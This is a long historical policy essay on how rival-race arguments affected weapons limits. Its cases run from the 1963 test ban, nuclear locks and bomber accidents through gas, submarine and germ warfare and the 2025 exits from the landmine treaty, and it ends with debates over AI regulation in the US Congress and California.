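On 30 July 1963 the director of central intelligence briefed the Joint Chiefs of Staff on Soviet nuclear weapons. His notes, in the CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963), put the Soviet Union ahead in the explosive power of very large weapons for their weight, and about level with the United States between 2 and 10 megatons. Two weeks later the Chiefs endorsed the test ban treaty, even though they expected it to stop the United States from ever closing the gap in very large weapons.

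The *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* gives the Joint Chiefs' reasons for supporting the limit. They had never considered the largest bombs important, and they thought the United States was clearly ahead in its overall ability to fight a nuclear war. They also thought the treaty might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China, which would make up for the technical disadvantages. The rivalry was therefore one of their reasons for supporting the limit.

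The Chiefs asked for four safeguards:

- a vigorous programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better detection of Soviet and Chinese tests

They worried most that the treaty would cause "euphoria" and make the West less willing to pay for defence, so they accepted a mutual limit on condition that the United States kept building.

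The Press (1963), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that some senators also feared the ban would work to Russia's advantage, and that Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, and John Stennis opposed it. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, met Kennedy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Kennedy then sent them a letter promising the safeguards, and the letter secured Dirksen's support. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

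The treaty did much more for public health than for arms control. The three governments that negotiated it stopped contaminating the air with nuclear tests. China and France stayed out, and by 1980 China had held 23 atmospheric tests and France 50. Underground testing became routine, and in 1971 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, credited underground tests with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles possible.

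The same bargain failed in 1999. The Joint Chiefs supported a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, with an updated set of safeguards, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. The Soviet Union had collapsed eight years earlier, so a limit can fail without an intense arms race.

### Keeping an accident from becoming a nuclear explosion

Most nuclear weapons contain a shell of ordinary explosive around a nuclear core. The shell has to go off at many points at once to squeeze the core evenly. A weapon is one-point safe if setting off the explosive at a single point, as a bullet or a fire might, does not cause a nuclear explosion.

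During the test pause, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, checked weapons for safety faults with experiments that released almost no nuclear energy. Thorn and Westervelt, in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, report that these experiments helped find faults in some of the weapons of the time. According to the summary, engineers could make some of the necessary changes only after testing resumed. The test pause thus delayed some safety improvements, so an officer who wanted to resume testing was not necessarily putting the arms race ahead of safety.

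One-point safety costs no readiness, because it adds no step to firing the weapon.

### Locks on the weapons in Europe

Coded locks added a step to using a nuclear weapon. In 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited bases in Europe where allied forces had American nuclear weapons. Chet Holifield, who chaired the committee, later said that American custody of these weapons was only token. He worried that a spy, a saboteur or a rebellious colonel might get hold of one. The committee proposed an electronic lock. Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive.

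In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes a paper by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who expected the work to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

Three months later General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that locks were useful where foreigners might seize a weapon. But he warned that a hurried device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect" if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. Holifield agreed that weapons on American ships didn't need locks. Both men wanted tighter limits on allies' access than on American forces.

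Lemnitzer's fear was reasonable, because the committee had found a base that relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Wiesner answered that an American officer with the unit could hold the code, which would leave the weapon as ready as before. This arrangement would still stop a disturbed individual, but it would give less protection if the officer joined a plot.

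Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapons accidents, reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and that they put readiness first. Officials changed the name of the locks on nuclear weapons from "prescribed action links" to "permissive action links", hoping the new name would sound less restrictive to the military.

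### Bombers that never landed

During the 1950s and 1960s the United States kept up to a dozen nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, according to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Deployments Disclosed*. The Pentagon feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy much of the fleet on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* identifies General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, as the programme's architect.

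In January 1966 one of the bombers collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The ordinary explosive in two of its hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, and more than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up. The flights continued, and two years later another bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) describes plutonium spread across miles of ice. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. Denmark did not allow nuclear weapons in Greenland or its airspace, as its foreign minister pointed out in a statement quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

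The Pentagon ended the armed flights the day after the Thule crash. This meant fewer bombers would survive a surprise attack, though by then the United States could also retaliate with missiles in silos and submarines. Senior defence officials had been trying to end the programme for several years, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear weapons accidents simply a fact of life* (2013), so the accident let them overcome their opponents.

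The political scientist Scott Sagan described a further danger in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The bomber near Thule was there to watch the radar station that would warn of Soviet missiles. If it had crashed into the station, commanders might have mistaken the sudden loss of contact for the start of an attack.

### Resistance that had little to do with the rival

In 1973 Bob Peurifoy became head of weapon development at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. He read the accident reports and decided that the country was "living on borrowed time". According to *Case study reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US*, he wanted to fit older weapons with new electrical safety systems. Managers objected that this would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that it would waste resources.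 Some older weapons that did not meet the standards set in 1968 stayed on alert until 1990.

These objections were about reputation and money, but the arms race may still have mattered indirectly. Stevens (2001) recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that his colleagues there treated the delivery dates for new weapons as absolute requirements.

The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* questions whether the danger justified the expense, estimating that weapon upgrades provide several orders of magnitude less safety benefit per dollar than other federal safety spending. The group opposed new weapons facilities that the government justified partly on safety grounds, so it had a reason to play down the risk. A calculation based on deaths in accidents would also miss Sagan's main worry, an accident that leads to war.

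No accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion, as critics of Sagan and Schlosser can also point out, but this record offers limited reassurance. The Air Force had only 25 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1968, and that record is consistent with a risk of a nuclear explosion as high as 11% per accident. The 1968 standard called for less than one in a million. The record is even less reassuring because some of the weapons in the early accidents did not have their nuclear cores installed.

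### Which limits got through

| Measure | Bound the rival? | Expected cost in the race | What prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pause, 1958 | Yes | Low, according to Bethe's panel | Fallout, Soviet pause | Lasted until 1961 |
| Complete test ban, 1963 | Yes | High, according to the Chiefs | Fallout, Cuban crisis | Failed |
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Yes | Acceptable with safeguards | Fallout, Cuban crisis | Passed |
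| Locks in Europe, 1962 | No | Low if local officers held the codes | Weak custody | Adopted |
| End of armed flights, 1968 | No | Fewer bombers safe from attack | Palomares and Thule | Adopted after Thule |
| Safety upgrades for older bombs | No | Money and effort | Earlier accidents | Delayed for years |

Binding the rival was neither necessary nor sufficient for a limit to succeed. Accidents helped safety measures win support, but the Palomares accident did not end the nuclear-armed bomber flights. The explanation that best fits the successes is that those measures put the United States at little disadvantage in the arms race. But these are only a handful of American cases, and the people who judged the disadvantage often already had a view on the measure.

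An accident also has to become known before it can build support for a limit. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plant in the Urals that made plutonium for bombs, after its cooling system failed. The authorities moved about 10,000 people from their homes but did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. Mayak's managers had put plutonium output first from the beginning and had dumped liquid waste into a nearby river. Haste may have contributed to the explosion, though cooling systems also fail in countries that are not in an arms race. The Palomares and Thule accidents, by contrast, happened in countries allied with the United States, where governments and newspapers could ask questions.

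### Testing "on an equal basis"

The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992. In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons. People disagreed about whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

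Taken literally, the phrase expresses reciprocity rather than race reasoning. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) reports experts' view that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. Bethe's panel made much the same case for a test ban in 1958.

Reciprocity also requires knowing what the other side is doing. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the experiment would improve detection of small nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the experiment imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a country muffles the shock from a nuclear explosion, and that critics accuse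 China of doing this in secret. The physicist Edward Teller had raised decoupling in 1958 as an argument against a test ban. This time the government simulated it to improve monitoring, the last of the Chiefs' four safeguards.

In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was also seeking to have American and Chinese officials visit each other's nuclear sites. China has the smaller arsenal, so it may share Khrushchev's reason for keeping inspectors out.

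## Weapon bans and war rules that were kept or dropped

Weapon bans and rules for fighting have to hold during a war, when leaders have the strongest reasons to break them. The United States and the Soviet Union never had to keep their nuclear test limits while fighting each other. A government at war may see its enemy use a banned weapon, know that the enemy has one in store, or only suspect a secret programme. Arms race warnings mostly concern the last two cases, because they describe what a rival has or will soon have.

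### Gas in 1915

By 1914 Germany, France and Britain had all signed the Hague Declaration of 1899, which banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. All three researched chemical weapons before the war anyway, according to Jones's *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*. Britain's War Office tested small tear gas shells in 1913 and 1914, according to Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas*.

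The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013) reports that the French army used so little tear gas in the first weeks of the war that the Germans never noticed. Germany fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian lines in January 1915. On 22 April it released 150 tonnes of chlorine from its trenches near Ypres in Belgium and let the wind carry the gas towards the French.

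Each side said the other had started gas warfare. According to Payne's *The Rationale for and the Deployment of Poisonous Gas* (2012), Germany insisted that the French had 30,000 gas shells when war broke out and had fired gas at German lines between 13 and 15 April. Scharre argues that fear of French work on gas may have spurred German research. But the alleged French attacks in April can't explain the German gas attack at Ypres, because Germany had already used gas against the Russians and could hardly have brought up 150 tonnes of chlorine in a week.

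Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, protested in the House of Lords that Germany, which had signed the Hague Declaration, was using gas where an attack within the rules might have failed (press report in Papers Past, *Asphyxiating Gases*). Sir John French, who commanded the British army on the Western Front, also condemned the attacks in public. He then urged Kitchener in a private cable to "turn their own weapon against them & stick at nothing" (quoted by Roos in an article for History.com). Kitchener built up a British gas programme.

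On 18 May 1915 a member of Parliament asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. The question mattered because the Germans had released their chlorine from cylinders. The minister, Harold Tennant, conceded that the text covered only projectiles but said its object was obviously to prevent the spread of gas by any means, according to Hansard (1915), the record of parliamentary debates. Four months later Britain copied the German method and released chlorine at Loos, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*.

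On Tennant's reading, the British attack at Loos broke the rule just as the German attack at Ypres had, unless the German breach had freed Britain from its promise. British leaders acted as if it had. A historian Roos interviewed describes their policy as responding in kind without escalating. This reciprocity fits Chu's finding that Americans treat the laws of war as a conditional promise.

Reciprocity is only part of the explanation. In November 1914, five months before Ypres, Britain had set up a committee to develop chemical weapons, so some officials were interested in gas before Germany gave them a justification. French's private argument was also about effectiveness. An enemy that uses a banned weapon both breaks a promise and shows what the weapon can do, so it is hard to tell which persuaded the generals.

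Gas killed or injured an estimated half a million people in the war. Governments then condemned it again, but *Persistent Fire*, a volume from the US National Defense University's press, notes that some joined the new treaties with reservations allowing them to use gas if an enemy did.

### A submarine rule that fell within hours

During the First World War, Germany declared zones in which its submarines would sink merchant ships, and Britain adopted the practice in retaliation, according to the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment on Admiral Karl Dönitz (reproduced on the French history site PHDN). In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and other naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were safe, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop.

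Many American submarine captains believed that they would be personally liable if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning, according to Wisecup (2010), in *Execute Against Japan*, a review of submarine officer Joel Ira Holwitt's book of the same name. *Down Went McGinty*, a 1932 article in a U.S. Naval Institute journal, even criticized the rule on attacking merchant ships as too permissive, because a submarine could now legally torpedo one for running away.

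On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor began, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The order authorised submarines to attack merchant ships without warning, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*.

According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Holwitt rejects the common view that the US Navy adopted unrestricted submarine warfare only because of Pearl Harbor. The order came about four and a half hours after the attack, which is very little time to overturn a treaty commitment from scratch. In *Whatever Sinks Your Boat*, Starrett reads Holwitt's history as an account of a sound strategic change that officers made "practically by military coup", in defiance of clear treaty obligations.

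The navy later admitted the breach. In 1946 Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had commanded submarines in the Pacific, told reporters that the London treaty had bound the United States and that starting unrestricted warfare had taken "moral courage of the highest order", according to a report in Papers Past.

Stark gave the order in response to an air raid on a naval base, before he knew how Japanese submarines would treat merchant ships. He was therefore not retaliating for a breach of the submarine rule, and no warning that Japan had better submarines prompted the order. Japan's shipping was an obvious target because the country was made up of islands and imported most of its oil. Pearl Harbor probably mattered because it removed the political resistance to a step that officers already had reasons to want.

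When the Allies tried Dönitz, the judges treated one side's duties as depending partly on what the other side had done. They declined to hold him guilty over his attacks on armed British merchant ships, partly because the Admiralty had ordered those ships to report submarines and to ram them if possible. Admiral Chester Nimitz also gave evidence that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare since its first day in the war.

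### Gas that stayed in store

Leaders sometimes ignored an enemy's breach of the rules. Wikisum's *Military culture and inadvertent escalation in World War II* summarises the political scientist Jeffrey Legro's comparison of bombing, submarine warfare and gas in that war. When German planes missed a target and dropped a few bombs on London, Churchill sent bombers to Berlin. Hitler had overlooked similar British mistakes. Britain also overlooked a German submarine's attack on a protected merchant ship, because its navy used submarines mainly for intelligence and for hunting other submarines. In Legro's view, armed forces treat an incident as a provocation when responding lets them fight the kind of war they already prefer.

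War History Online's *Why Wasn’t Poison Gas Used In WWII?* reports that before the Second World War, few experts doubted that the great powers would use chemical weapons. Gas suited neither the Royal Air Force's bombing plans nor the German army's fast-moving tactics, and both sides ignored incidents that could have served as an excuse to use it. Historians still disagree about why the main powers in Europe did not use chemical weapons on each other's troops.

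Fear of retaliation has the most direct evidence. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, said at Nuremberg that the army relied so heavily on horses that Allied gas would have crippled its supplies. The chemist Otto Ambros gave Hitler an exaggerated account of how devastating an Allied counterattack would be. Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* reports both details. It also contrasts Egypt's use of gas in Yemen in the 1960s, against royalist fighters who could not reply in kind, with the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, in which nobody used gas. Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China had also used gas on opponents who could do little in return.

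Germany was also less ready to use chemical weapons than its enemies feared. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points out that many of the newest agents did not exist in deliverable form when the war began. Conventional attacks succeeded early on, and raw materials then ran short. He thinks that, besides these practical reasons, fear of retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces.

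A third possibility is that leaders felt bound by a norm. Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar compared norms and deterrence statistically and found that a strong norm against use was the most convincing explanation for the decline of chemical warfare between states. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, a reply in the same journal, argues that they presented some data inaccurately and that other explanations may undermine the result. Whatever norm existed did not stop the Nazi government from murdering prisoners in gas chambers.

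The same fact counts against the idea that Hitler felt a personal horror of gas after serving in the First World War, where it was widely used. In a HistoryNet article, a historian who has taught the subject for 25 years admits to having no really satisfactory answer.

Fear of retaliation was probably a major reason the ban on gas warfare held in Europe during the Second World War, and Germany's lack of preparation also helped. If so, alarming accounts of the enemy's strength helped keep a limit in place, which is the opposite of what critics of race framing expect. This was possible because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using gas in war but not making it, so a government that feared the enemy's gas could stockpile its own and still obey the rule. A limit on building or testing a weapon does not leave that option.

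### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Soviet Union treated the Geneva Protocol as a promise not to use germ weapons first and kept developing them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Its programme began in 1928, when no other country had one.

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive germ weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty to ban germ weapons. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text but removed the British provisions for on-site inspection and a ban on research. Instruments abroad could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which made the 1963 test ban easier to trust, but they could not detect a germ laboratory.

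Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its offensive programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The programme, which Soviet leaders hid for decades, eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and could start producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

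American intelligence may have given the Soviet Union a reason to cheat. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet scientists about American chemical and germ weapons research. After November 1969 they also used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

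Researchers disagree about the effect, and Leitenberg appears on both sides. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) describes a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which found that Soviet officials apparently increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. Two years later, Leitenberg told the US House of Representatives that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. He based this on interviews with former officials and senior scientists in the programme.

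Both claims can be true, since a false belief could have increased production of one weapon in a programme that leaders already wanted to expand. Leitenberg also notes that the Central Committee documents he obtained never mention the American messages, but those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American work could be happening, but the programme continued.

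The Soviet programme's lifespan is better evidence that suspicion was not the main cause. The programme began before there was a rival programme to fear, and it continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Leitenberg says a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and officials responsible for arms production kept it going. Military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev about it. He knew it was illegal, but repeatedly denied its existence while American and British leaders pressed him to close it. Boris Yeltsin promised to abolish it in 1992, then left the same officials in their posts.

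In 1949, most of Oppenheimer's committee hoped that one-sided American restraint on the hydrogen bomb would set an example. American restraint on germ weapons later helped produce a treaty, but the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme anyway.

### Leaving the landmine ban

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 forbids its members ever to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland joined between 2003 and 2012, so the ban bound them and the other members but not Russia, the country they feared most.

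On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty so that their forces would have "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025). Finland's government began preparing its own exit two weeks later. Where vote counts are available, parliaments approved withdrawal by wide margins, as Meduza's *Lithuanian parliament votes to withdraw from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reported for Lithuania and Newsday reported for Finland.

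| Country | Parliament's vote in 2025 | Formal notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | April, in favour | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | May, 107 to 0, with 3 abstentions | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June, in favour | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | June, 157 to 18 | 10 July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Poland | June, in favour | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

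#### What changed their minds

The official reasons for leaving the mine ban treaty centred on Russia's conduct and the one-sidedness of the ban. Estonia (2025) told a meeting of treaty members in Geneva that a ban binding only one side may not protect a country from enemy mines, but may stop it from using its own to hold back an invasion. Its foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said Estonia must not accept "unilateral restrictions on armaments that the adversary does not observe" (quoted in RBC-Ukraine, *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025). President Alexander Stubb of Finland stressed that Russia was outside the treaty and used mines ruthlessly (Ukrainian News, *Finland votes to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty over Russian threat*).

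All five countries had accepted the ban knowing that Russia had mines and had refused to join, so that alone had not deterred them. By 2025 they had watched Russia invade a neighbour and use mines on a huge scale. They had also seen that mines were effective. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes the fortified line of more than 800 kilometres, with dense minefields, that helped Russia blunt Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023.

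The Polish and Baltic defense ministers recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so something else may explain the timing. The United States had just suggested that it might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO allies, according to Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. Doubts about an ally can weaken support for a weapons limit even when there is no news about the enemy.

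The treaty also requires a country that is at war when its six months' notice ends to remain a member until the war is over. The drafters presumably wanted to stop members from abandoning the ban when they most wanted mines, but the clause gave frightened members a reason to leave in peacetime. Ukraine, which is at war and so cannot leave, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members rejected this because the text has no provision for suspension. Delval and Rogers argue that Russia's neighbours left while they still lawfully could.

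Fear of Russia did not lead all its neighbours to leave the mine ban treaty. Norway stayed, though its border with Russia is short and far in the north. Belarus, Russia's ally, is also a member and had destroyed all 3.4 million of its mines by April 2017, according to Ivanova (2026), writing for the Belarusian think tank Minsk Dialogue. Its membership did little to reassure Poland and the Baltic states, because Russian troops had invaded Ukraine through Belarus.

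Lithuania had already left another treaty in March 2025, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives. Arms Control Today reports that Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that month that Poland was considering leaving it too, although Poland had never joined.

#### Objections and promises

Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was gravely concerned, that 101 Nobel laureates, including former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, warned of harm to civilians, and that African states led by South Africa urged the five states to reconsider. It calls the parliamentary approvals formal but rushed. Finland's government had taken comments on its draft for a month and received them from 42 organisations and six individuals, according to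 the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government proposal on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention submitted to Parliament* (2025).

In December 2025 the remaining members of the Mine Ban Treaty expressed "regret" that other countries had left. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought that was too weak (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Canada also regretted the exits but blamed Russia for them.

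The five governments did not renounce the laws of war. In its formal notice (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025), Estonia called the exit "a limited and proportionate response" and reaffirmed the Geneva Conventions and the duty to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. Finland promised to respect its other obligations and keep supporting mine clearance. According to Delval and Rogers, the Baltic states plan to lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting breaks out.

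These promises are real limits, but they are vaguer than the treaty ban they replace. The treaty barred officers from using anti-personnel mines at all, whereas "all feasible precautions" lets commanders judge what is feasible during an invasion. Wallace's experiments on torture suggest that vague rules are also worse than precise ones at keeping public support.

The Ottawa Treaty had 162 members by late 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finland finished destroying its stockpile of one million mines in 2015, but now planned to buy one million for €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, contrasts this reversal with Finland's campaign for international limits on AI. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland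 and Finland together plan to produce millions of mines.

Members of Estonia's parliament proposed lifting a domestic ban on transferring mines as a result of the country's exit from the Mine Ban Treaty, according to the Riigikogu's *The National Defence Committee initiated a Bill for allowing transfer of landmines*. The United States is not a party to the treaty, and in December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that let American commanders use mines anywhere in the world. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84% of them were civilians.

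### Use, possession and suspicion

| Leaders | What they knew or believed about the enemy | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, April 1915 | Accused France of having and using gas | Used chlorine |
| Britain, 1915 | The enemy had used gas on a large scale | Used chlorine five months later |
| United States, 1941 | The enemy had attacked its fleet | Dropped the submarine rule the same day |
| Germany, 1939–45 | The enemy could retaliate with gas | Did not use gas in battle |
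| Soviet Union, 1971 | Had false reports of a secret American programme | Expanded its own in secret |
| Five European states, 2025 | Russia had always had mines and was now using them in Ukraine | Left the treaty with notice |

An enemy's use of force did the most to make leaders drop restrictions. It preceded the British, American and European reversals, including those in 2025, when the enemy had attacked a different country. An enemy's possession of a restricted weapon had the least effect. Russia's neighbours kept their mine ban for more than a decade although Russia was not bound by one, and Hitler had a reason not to use gas because he expected that the enemy could respond with it.

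The effect of suspecting a secret programme is harder to judge, because most of the people who suspected one had other reasons to want the weapon. Germany was preparing its gas attack before the French attacks it complained of, and the Soviet programme was four decades old when the false American messages began. Claims about the enemy may have strengthened the case for breaking the rule in both countries, but the record doesn't show that they changed the mind of anyone who had supported the rule.

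Countries that see a weapon used are usually at war or close to it, so the comparison mixes the effect of the enemy's breach with the effect of fearing defeat, and adding more cases might not separate the two. Stark's order suggests that fear of defeat, or anger after an attack, can lead a country to drop a rule even when the enemy has not broken it. Peacetime leaders who hear only that a rival's weapons are improving face a much weaker version of that pressure.

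## The race argument in AI law and policy

Peacetime leaders have often had to decide whether to limit AI after hearing that a rival is improving. American companies have cited China as a reason not to regulate technology since at least 2018. Some of the rules they opposed survived and others did not.

### What Congress talked about

Daniel Schiff, one of the two researchers who emailed state legislators about AI, measured how the subject first spread through Congress. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress between January 2017 and December 2019, along with 4.9 million tweets by the public. He used keywords to find three frames, and a tweet could contain more than one:

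- **innovation**, about economic growth
- **ethics**, about harms such as bias and unsafe systems
- **competition**, about the danger of losing to China

At the start of 2017, members of Congress hardly mentioned ethics or competition when they tweeted about AI. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of their AI tweets mentioned competition and about half mentioned ethics. Attention to competition did not displace attention to ethics while both topics were new.

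In weeks when the public tweeted much more about AI than usual, Congress tweeted about it roughly 22% more. Schiff found no such link for tweets that framed AI as a competition, and suggests that members may listen to military and foreign policy experts on that subject instead. But he could easily have missed a link, because members sent only 187 of these tweets in three years, little more than one a week.

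Tweets show what members paid attention to, not how they voted. Keywords also can't show whether someone who mentions China wants fewer rules or more.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and identifies a theme it calls "AI nationalism". Christina Montgomery of IBM asked senators for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than of the technology itself. Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia AI, agreed that something had to be done but warned against rules like China's. Gupta was treating China as a bad example rather than as a fast competitor, though an opponent of regulation can use either argument.

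### How the race story spread

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears about Chinese AI to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon appealed to those fears. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions in public money by warning intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of Facebook data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

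In its 2025 comments to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Fear of China probably did not motivate all of these proposals.

Other people who spread the story had no products to sell, and some of them feared AI as well as China. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford before he worked on a national commission that warned of Chinese progress in 2021. WIRED linked him, among others, to the Biden administration's limits on chip exports. Axios reported that senior Biden officials privately said they calculated every move to keep China from getting to advanced AI first. Yet in 2023 Biden imposed a one-sided limit by ordering developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

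The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), says the US-China race for dominance is largely a fiction and the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Transformer based much of its article on a paper he co-wrote, and its main funder also supports work on catastrophic AI risk, so the publication is not neutral in arguments about regulation.

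### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he argues that the belief depends on three promises, all of them false:

| Promise | Abiri's reply |
|---|---|
| Speed produces a lasting lead | The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months |
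| Fewer rules mean faster innovation | Clear rules reduce uncertainty, and environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD |
| Deregulation makes a country safer | It helps adversaries spread disinformation, puts biological weapons within more people's reach and leads to AI that nobody can control |

His first reply is strongest against abolishing rules permanently, because a country that does so gains only a few months' lead. It is weaker against someone who thinks a few months could be decisive. In Armstrong's model, a gap that narrows so quickly would make cutting corners more tempting. The second reply relies partly on companies' own reports about well-designed rules and on evidence from industries where a rival's lead was not a military threat.

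Abiri asks whether deregulation improves security, not whether the race framing caused the deregulation. He thinks the belief that deregulation improves security persists because it serves companies that want freedom from regulation and politicians who want simple stories. If he is right, many of the people who repeat it would have opposed the rules anyway.

### State laws and the attempt to stop them

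In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He said he objected to the bill because it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their uses were.

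A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the American frontier, so if fear of China had driven the veto, Newsom should have been more reluctant to sign a safety law in 2025 than in 2024. But SB 53 was weaker than the bill he vetoed, which could also explain why he signed it.

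In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large tax and spending bill. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI arms race, according to Abiri. In July the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

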